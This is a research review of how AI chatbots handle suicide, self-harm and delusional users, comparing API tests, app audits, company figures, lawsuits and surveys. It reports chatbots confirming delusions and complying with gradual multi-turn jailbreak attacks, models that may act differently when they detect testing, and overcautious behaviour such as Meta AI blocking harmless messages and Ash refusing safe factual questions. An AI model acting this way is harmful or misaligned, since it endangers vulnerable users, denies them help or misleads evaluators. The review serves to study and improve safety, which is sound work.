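In DelusionEval, by contrast, GPT-4o was safer through the API than in the original app conversations. Memory may explain some of the gap that selection does not. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, which have no memory of earlier ones. A fresh chat in the app could therefore have been safer than the API, while a chat that drew on months of delusional conversations was more dangerous.

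The experiment is small, and the two assistants agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the harmful and helpful totals). The main results were the same when GPT-5 did the marking. But they apply to versions from 2025 and might have been different in another month. In August, GPT-5 in the API showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on these openings. By early October the proportions had reversed, and OpenAI's update of 3 October probably accounts for much of the change.

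### Whether today's apps are safer than the API

Transluce is best placed to answer this because it has privileged access to three developers. It found that, apart from crisis banners, models are not generally safer in the apps than through the API. The GPT-5 results in the table are consistent with this, since the 0.31-point gap in harmful behaviour could easily be due to chance. For long conversations, API tests therefore seem a reasonable guide to how recent models behave in their apps.

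Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, reused the 30 questions about suicide from the 2025 RAND study. In March 2026 they put each question to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 100 times through the app and 100 times through the API, for a total of 30,000 replies. A language model judged whether each reply answered the question directly.

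| Questions | Direct answers, API | Direct answers, apps |
|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| All 30 | 77.4% | 62.2% |

Four of the five chatbots, taken together, gave direct answers about 59% of the time in their apps and 79% of the time through the API. Gemini gave direct answers slightly more often in its app (76.7%) than through the API (71.0%).

How directly a chatbot answers is an imperfect measure of how safe its answer is. When a user with suicidal thoughts asks for advice, a reply that urges them to call a helpline counts as direct, while one that declines to discuss self-harm counts as indirect. The study's examples of indirect replies also include failed web searches. The result for the very-high-risk questions is the most meaningful, because clinicians had judged that answering them could be dangerous, but there were only six such questions.

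Both studies could be right, because an explicit question about suicide is easy for a filter or a hidden instruction to catch. In Transluce's conversations, the danger often builds over many messages, none of which would trigger a filter on its own. Cantor and colleagues also counted only whether a chatbot answered, so their test would not detect a model confirming a delusion.

### Four apps under deliberate attack

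In May and June 2026, Steel and colleagues tested how easily a determined user could get harmful material out of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. An attacking model began each conversation harmlessly and worked towards a harmful request over up to 20 turns. A run counted as a failure if a judge model found that the chatbot had fully complied.

| Chatbot | Failures, API | Failures, app | Model in the app |
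|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | Gemini 3.5 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | Mostly GPT-5.3-mini, sometimes GPT-5.5 |
| Claude | 2% | 7% | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Meta AI | No API | 5% | Not disclosed |

These percentages cover six kinds of harm: self-harm among children, cyberbullying, intimate images made without consent, hatred, violence and terrorism. Only 12 of the 60 runs behind each figure concerned self-harm, and half of those were about disordered eating, so a chatbot could have a high overall rate and still handle suicide well.

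Gemini's app was no safer than its API, and the five-point difference could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT's app did much better than its API, but Steel and colleagues tested a different model, GPT-5.3-chat, through the API, so they could not tell whether the app's safeguards or the change of model explained the gap.

The audit also compared two successive versions of Gemini Flash through the API, and the newer one did much better on self-harm. Attacks succeeded in 10 of 12 runs against the older version and 4 of 12 against the newer, and the number of runs in which the model offered a crisis resource rose from 2 to 9. If the runs were independent, two equally safe versions would differ this much in successful self-harm attacks only about 4% of the time. Several runs repeated the same attack, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The audit's summary reports no improvement, which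 is true of the six harms together (58% failures for the older version and 62% for the newer), because results on cyberbullying and terrorism got worse.

In the self-harm runs, Claude's app offered a crisis resource in 11 of 12 conversations, ChatGPT's in 6 and Gemini's in 5. Meta AI rarely had the chance to offer one, because its filter blocked 10 of the 12 conversations. The filter often reacted to a harmless opening message and locked the account for 24 hours. The audit doesn't penalise this, but someone who writes to Meta AI about a bad week and is locked out has lost a possible route to help.

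Across all the chatbots, 49 self-harm runs included a crisis resource such as a helpline, and in three of them the model still supplied what the attacker wanted. Most of the resources appeared within the first four turns, before the requests became dangerous.

Few people in distress behave like this attacker, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how models handle ordinary conversations. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which Steel and colleagues list as a limitation. The research they cite finds this behavior in current leading models generally, but does not show that it has improved any model's scores on suicide or delusion.

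### Safeguards around the model

Some of the protections companies have added since 2024 work outside the model and are missing from most tests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one example, safety summaries. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a separate model writes a short factual note about them. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it in later chats only if a serious safety concern arises. If a user says on Monday that they want to die and asks an ambiguous question on Wednesday, ChatGPT can use the note to interpret the question.

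OpenAI tested the summaries on difficult cases in which the risk emerged over several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. A related change to training improved them by 50% within long single conversations. OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after the changes. If the increases are relative, 39% could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The starting rate cannot have been above 72%, so ChatGPT had been failing at least 28% of these cases.

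The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may contain mistakes. A mistake could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a warning sign, though OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusion or mania, where a record of earlier chats might be just as useful.

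Rerouting is harder to evaluate because outsiders cannot test it at scale. It helps only if the second model is safer than the first. Moving someone from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in October 2025 was probably an improvement, but moving them from GPT-5 Instant to GPT-5 Thinking may not have been, since the updated Instant did much better than Thinking on OpenAI's mental-health test that autumn.

Other safeguards try to bring in another person. OpenAI says that ChatGPT connects people with someone they trust when needed, but gives no results. Anthropic told Axios that it uses classifiers, a kind of filter, to recognise signs of crisis and offer support in real time. If these measures lead to a phone call, they could matter more than the wording of a reply, but a test of replies cannot detect that call.

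Safeguards for teenagers depend on whether the company knows a user's age. According to Steel and colleagues, none of the four companies verifies it at sign-up. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating age from signs such as when an account is active, and it applies teenage settings if the estimate is under 18 or uncertain. Adults can remove these restrictions with a selfie or identity document. Meta also estimates age, and in early 2026 it began letting parents in four countries supervise their children's AI chats. Google lets parents turn on Gemini for children under 13, with extra filters. Anthropic allows only adults, and asks for proof of age if it suspects a user is younger.

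None of the companies publishes the error rate of its age estimates, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how often ChatGPT misclassifies a 15-year-old as an adult and applies the adult settings.

### Free and paid versions

Two people who use the same app on the same day may be talking to different models. Using a free ChatGPT account, Steel and colleagues mostly got GPT-5.3-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5.3 Instant in OpenAI's tables. Some conversations began with the flagship GPT-5.5 and switched to the smaller model partway through, so a person in crisis could lose access to the stronger model as the conversation became serious.

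The free Gemini account alternated between two models and received 3.1 Flash-Lite 40% of the time. In DelusionEval, a preview version of that model confirmed delusions about twice as often as the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. But some small models did better than larger ones in the same test, so users cannot judge how safe a model is by its size.

Studies of apps often use paid accounts, as Kirgis and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did, so their results may not apply to free users. The *JAMA Psychiatry* study did include free ChatGPT, which handled psychotic statements worse than the paid default. But paid accounts were not always safer, because only subscribers could choose GPT-4o when OpenAI brought it back in August 2025.

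## Whether fewer people are being harmed

Tests of chatbot replies cannot show by themselves whether fewer people are being harmed. A newer model can give bad replies less often and still give more of them in total, if enough additional people in distress turn to chatbots. A bad reply does not always harm the person who reads it.

### Rates and totals

The harm from bad replies is the product of three quantities:

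harm = conversations with people at risk × share with a bad reply × chance that a bad reply leads to harm

The total number of bad replies depends on how many conversations chatbots have with people at risk and on the share of those conversations that get a bad reply. Tests estimate only the share. If the share falls by a fraction f, the total stays the same if the number of those conversations grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). For a 65% fall, that factor is 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.86.

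| Fall in the rate | Where the figure comes from | Growth that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | OpenAI's clinicians, GPT-4o to the October 2025 GPT-5, mental health | 1.64-fold |
| 65% | OpenAI's estimate from real conversations, August to October 2025 | 2.86-fold |
| 96.7% | DelusionEval, GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, confirming delusions | About 30-fold |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and more than a billion in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If conversations with people at risk also doubled, a 65% fall in the rate of bad replies would mean 30% fewer of them in total, but a 39% fall would mean 22% more. Whether the total rose or fell therefore depends on which estimate of the improvement is more accurate.

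The number of these conversations may have grown faster than the number of users. Almost one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 now use AI for mental health advice, up from one in eight a year earlier, according to a survey of 1,727 people that the Harvard researcher Hao Yu describes in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026). If ChatGPT's users have doubled and each now has 43% more conversations while at risk, the increase is enough to cancel a 65% fall.

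Growth in chatbot use could prevent more harm than the remaining bad replies cause, if good replies lead some untreated people to get help. Yu points out that only half of young people who need mental health treatment get it, and a chatbot is available at any hour.

The average danger of a bad reply may also change. Suppose that an older model gives 900 bad replies in brief chats and 100 in months-long ones, and that those in the long chats are ten times as likely to lead to harm. If a newer model eliminates 650 of the bad replies in brief chats but none in the long ones, the total falls by 65% but the expected harm falls by only 34%. This is a realistic concern because GPT-5.4 became less safe in DelusionEval as the conversation history grew.

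### OpenAI's estimates from real conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates from ChatGPT's production traffic, meaning the conversations that real users have with it.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in replies that do not fully comply with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
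| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. With a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people a week and 0.07% would be 700,000.

OpenAI measured all three falls from the GPT-5 version of 15 August 2025, so they cover about two months and do not measure progress since GPT-4o. It did not publish the rates before or after. It attributes the fall for suicide and self-harm to both the new model and added safeguards. A reply can also fail to comply fully without being dangerous.

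Figures for such rare events depend heavily on the detector that finds them. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 0.16% of users, most of them wrongly. If an engineer then halves the false alarms, the flagged share drops to 0.11%, although no user's health has changed. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, but has not published the detector's error rates.

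The detector can also distort the measured rate of bad replies. Suppose it flags 100 conversations, of which 50 involve real risk and 20 of those contain a bad reply, for a rate of 20%. If a later version flags the same 50 plus 150 harmless ones, the rate falls to 10% with no change in the model. The rate also excludes conversations that the detector misses, and a chatbot may well miss the same faint signs. The 65% falls therefore apply only to the crises that OpenAI's software can recognise.

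OpenAI warned that its prevalence estimates might change substantially, but it does not appear to have updated them in 2026. The only finding its system cards that year included from trials with real users was no increase in bad replies about self-harm. OpenAI also issued its first report on teenage users in October. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays the report's average usage figure of under 15 minutes a day, but this does not show how many teenagers were in distress.

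Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined a different problem. It analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might be undermining a user's own judgment about beliefs, values or actions, and found that such conversations were becoming more common. The rise may come from changes in what people ask, and most of these conversations need not involve a mental health crisis. Users tended to like them at the time but rated them poorly when they seemed to have acted on the advice, so a thumbs-up is weak evidence that a conversation did no harm.

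### Test failures and real failures

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared published tests with real use of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they had an interest in a good result.

They first ran four existing test sets on Ash and three OpenAI models through the API, with GPT-4o as the judge. Two of the sets were the RAND questions about suicide and a selection of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts. Each model answered every item 100 times.

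| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, ten prompts on suicide and self-harm | 12% | 44% | 29% | 0.4% |
| The same, after the user gives an innocent reason | 13% | 54% | 23% | 10% |
| Direct answers, six very-high-risk questions | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Direct answers, five high-risk questions | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Direct answers, four very-low-risk questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.3% |

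OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on every measure of risk, and GPT-5.2 reversed only part of that decline on most of them. The first two rows are based on only ten prompts, so a few prompts could account for the whole rise. Even so, those rows fit the earlier evidence that a model can improve at handling delusions while getting worse at withholding harmful material.

Ash's rates were low partly because it avoided answering questions. It directly answered only about one in twenty of the safest ones, which ask for facts such as national statistics.

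The other two tests were too easy to reveal differences between the models. One of them, a series of attempts to trick a chatbot into giving harmful information, also included GPT-4o. The judge passed at least 98.9% of each model's replies, so the test cannot show whether models got better or worse.

The researchers then audited 20,000 conversations from Ash users who had agreed to the use of their data, half from September 2025 and half from December. A judge model flagged 800 conversations for suicide or self-harm risk. Ash's own detector, which triggers a crisis banner, had caught 456 of these. Clinical psychologists read the other 344 and found real risk in 80. In 77 of those, the chatbot itself had given crisis resources. The remaining three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent, and in one of them the chatbot had persuaded the user to contact someone but had given no hotline number.

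Three missed cases in 20,000 conversations is 0.015%, far below most of the failure rates in the tests. But most of those conversations involved no risk, while nearly every test prompt was about a dangerous subject. Among the 536 flagged conversations that the psychologists did not rule out, the rate is about 0.6%, slightly higher than Ash's 0.4% in the first row of the table.

Even these two figures measure different failures. The tests counted harmful replies from the model alone, while the audit counted missing crisis resources in the whole product. Nobody checked whether Ash had written something harmful in the 456 conversations where the detector worked, so a reply that encouraged self-harm beneath a crisis banner would have passed the audit. Stamatis and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because the psychologists never saw conversations that the judge had missed.

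The fall from three missed cases in September to none in December is not evidence of progress either, because the threshold for sending a conversation to the psychologists rose from one flag in four runs of the judge to three.

The audit shows that a company can check real conversations at scale, and that failure rates on hard test prompts overstate how often a product fails in ordinary use. It cannot show whether a better test score predicts fewer real failures, because that would require both test scores and real-world failure rates for several models. It also leaves out delusion and mania.

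### Lawsuits, press cases and clinical reports

Unlike tests, individual cases can show both what a chatbot wrote and what happened next. Court proceedings may also produce complete chat logs that identify the model version. But counting cases is a poor way to compare old and new models, because harm takes time to become public.

Adam Raine's parents sued four months after his death, and a clinician who writes up a case for a journal may take much longer. Suppose two models each contribute to 100 serious cases in their first three months, and 10% of cases become public within three months and 60% within eighteen. The older model would have 60 known cases when the newer one had 10, even though they had done equal harm. GPT-6.2 was less than three weeks old at the start of December 2026, so a lack of known cases involving it is almost no evidence that it is safe.

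Public attention also affects how many cases are counted. After the first lawsuits, families were more likely to look through a relative's chats, and reporters were more likely to publish what they found. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety. Such inquiries may also uncover old cases, which would make the problem seem to be growing even after the models had improved.

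Clinicians can only record chatbot use they know about. Yu told Powell that most of the young people who used AI for mental health had not told a parent or a doctor.

GPT-4o is by far the most common model in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues gathered, the best-documented collection of cases. But for over a year it was the main model in the most widely used chatbot, so it would appear often even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. A fair comparison would divide each model's cases by the time vulnerable people spent using it, and nobody outside the companies has that figure. The tests in earlier sections are much better evidence that GPT-4o was unusually bad with delusions.

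It is unclear whether any documented case involves a model released in 2026. Raine died before such models existed, and Moore and colleagues found some of their participants through a survey that closed in January 2026. Later press reports may cover newer models, but they often name only the product. One example is the headline of CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, about the delusions of ChatGPT users.

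Reviews of such evidence have the same problems. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, describes a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that links heavy emotional use of chatbots to worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts. The paper draws on existing research about both companion apps and general assistants, so it is much more useful for judging whether chatbots can do harm than whether the newest ones do less harm.

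### Suicide statistics and surveys

Population figures don't depend on publicity, but a new model's effect would be hard to find in them. If a country records 50,000 suicides a year, chance alone could move that number by about 440 in either direction, so the effect of a model that prevented 100 deaths would be undetectable. Unemployment, drug supply and access to treatment also change from year to year. And because a company can move nearly all its users to a new model at about the same time, there is often no similar group still using the old one for comparison.

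Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, found that people's wellbeing was more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched the answers to usage data, according to *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026). Just under 70% said that life was going well or very well.

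The link could run in either direction, since people who feel well may find it easier to use AI deliberately. Only 28% of the original group took part in September, and someone in crisis is probably less likely to answer a second survey. The sample is also too small to measure rare emergencies. If Claude's users resemble ChatGPT's, about three of the 2,192 would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and one or two of psychosis or mania. Wellbeing could also rise or fall between March and September for many reasons besides a new model.

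Random assignment helps separate cause from effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect, and the difference remained two weeks after the experiment ended. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state or general psychological wellbeing.

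That is good evidence about using AI compared with not using it, but it does not compare one model with another. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about one person in a group of 625 would be expected to show signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

### Studies that could show the effect of a new model

A staggered release would provide the missing comparison. The company would give the new model to a random half of its users a few weeks before the rest, and researchers would compare what happened to the two groups:

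effect = change among users with the new model − change among users still on the old one

If two groups of users are given different versions of a model, anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession or a celebrity's suicide, does not change the difference between them. Releasing a model to paying subscribers first, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon, is less useful because people who pay may differ from those who do not. Companies already compare versions on real users, but they would need to track the users as well as the replies, asking them weeks later whether they had harmed themselves or found help.

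The same method would improve claims about smaller features. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. Some of them would have stopped anyway, and OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random group.

To measure the most serious outcomes, researchers could ask users for permission to link their accounts to hospital records. An independent body could hold both sets of data and release only totals, so that the company never saw anyone's medical history. If 1% of users who show signs of suicidal planning needed emergency care for self-harm within a month, and a new model lowered this to 0.8%, a study would need about 35,000 such users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 70,000 is far larger than any survey so far, but it is less than 5% of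 the 1.5 million people a week implied by OpenAI's estimate.

Researchers would have to choose these participants based on conversations from before the new model was released. Otherwise, a model that made people more willing to mention suicide would change who was in the study. They would also need to ask for consent while people were well, since someone in acute psychosis or mania may be unable to give it. People who refuse may be at higher risk than those who agree, so the result might not apply to them.

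Studying past model changes is a weaker alternative. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the model's remaining users all had to switch on a known date. With their consent, researchers could compare their hospital visits before and after the switch. However, some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, so distress at losing it could hide any benefit from the safer model.

Companies can also let outsiders study conversations without handing over the text. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses designed by outside partners on Claude conversations from April and May, about 250,000 each for Stanford and Oxford. Researchers could compare conversations from before and after a new model's release to check whether bad replies to people in crisis became rarer in real use. They would still need surveys or health records to learn what happened to those people.
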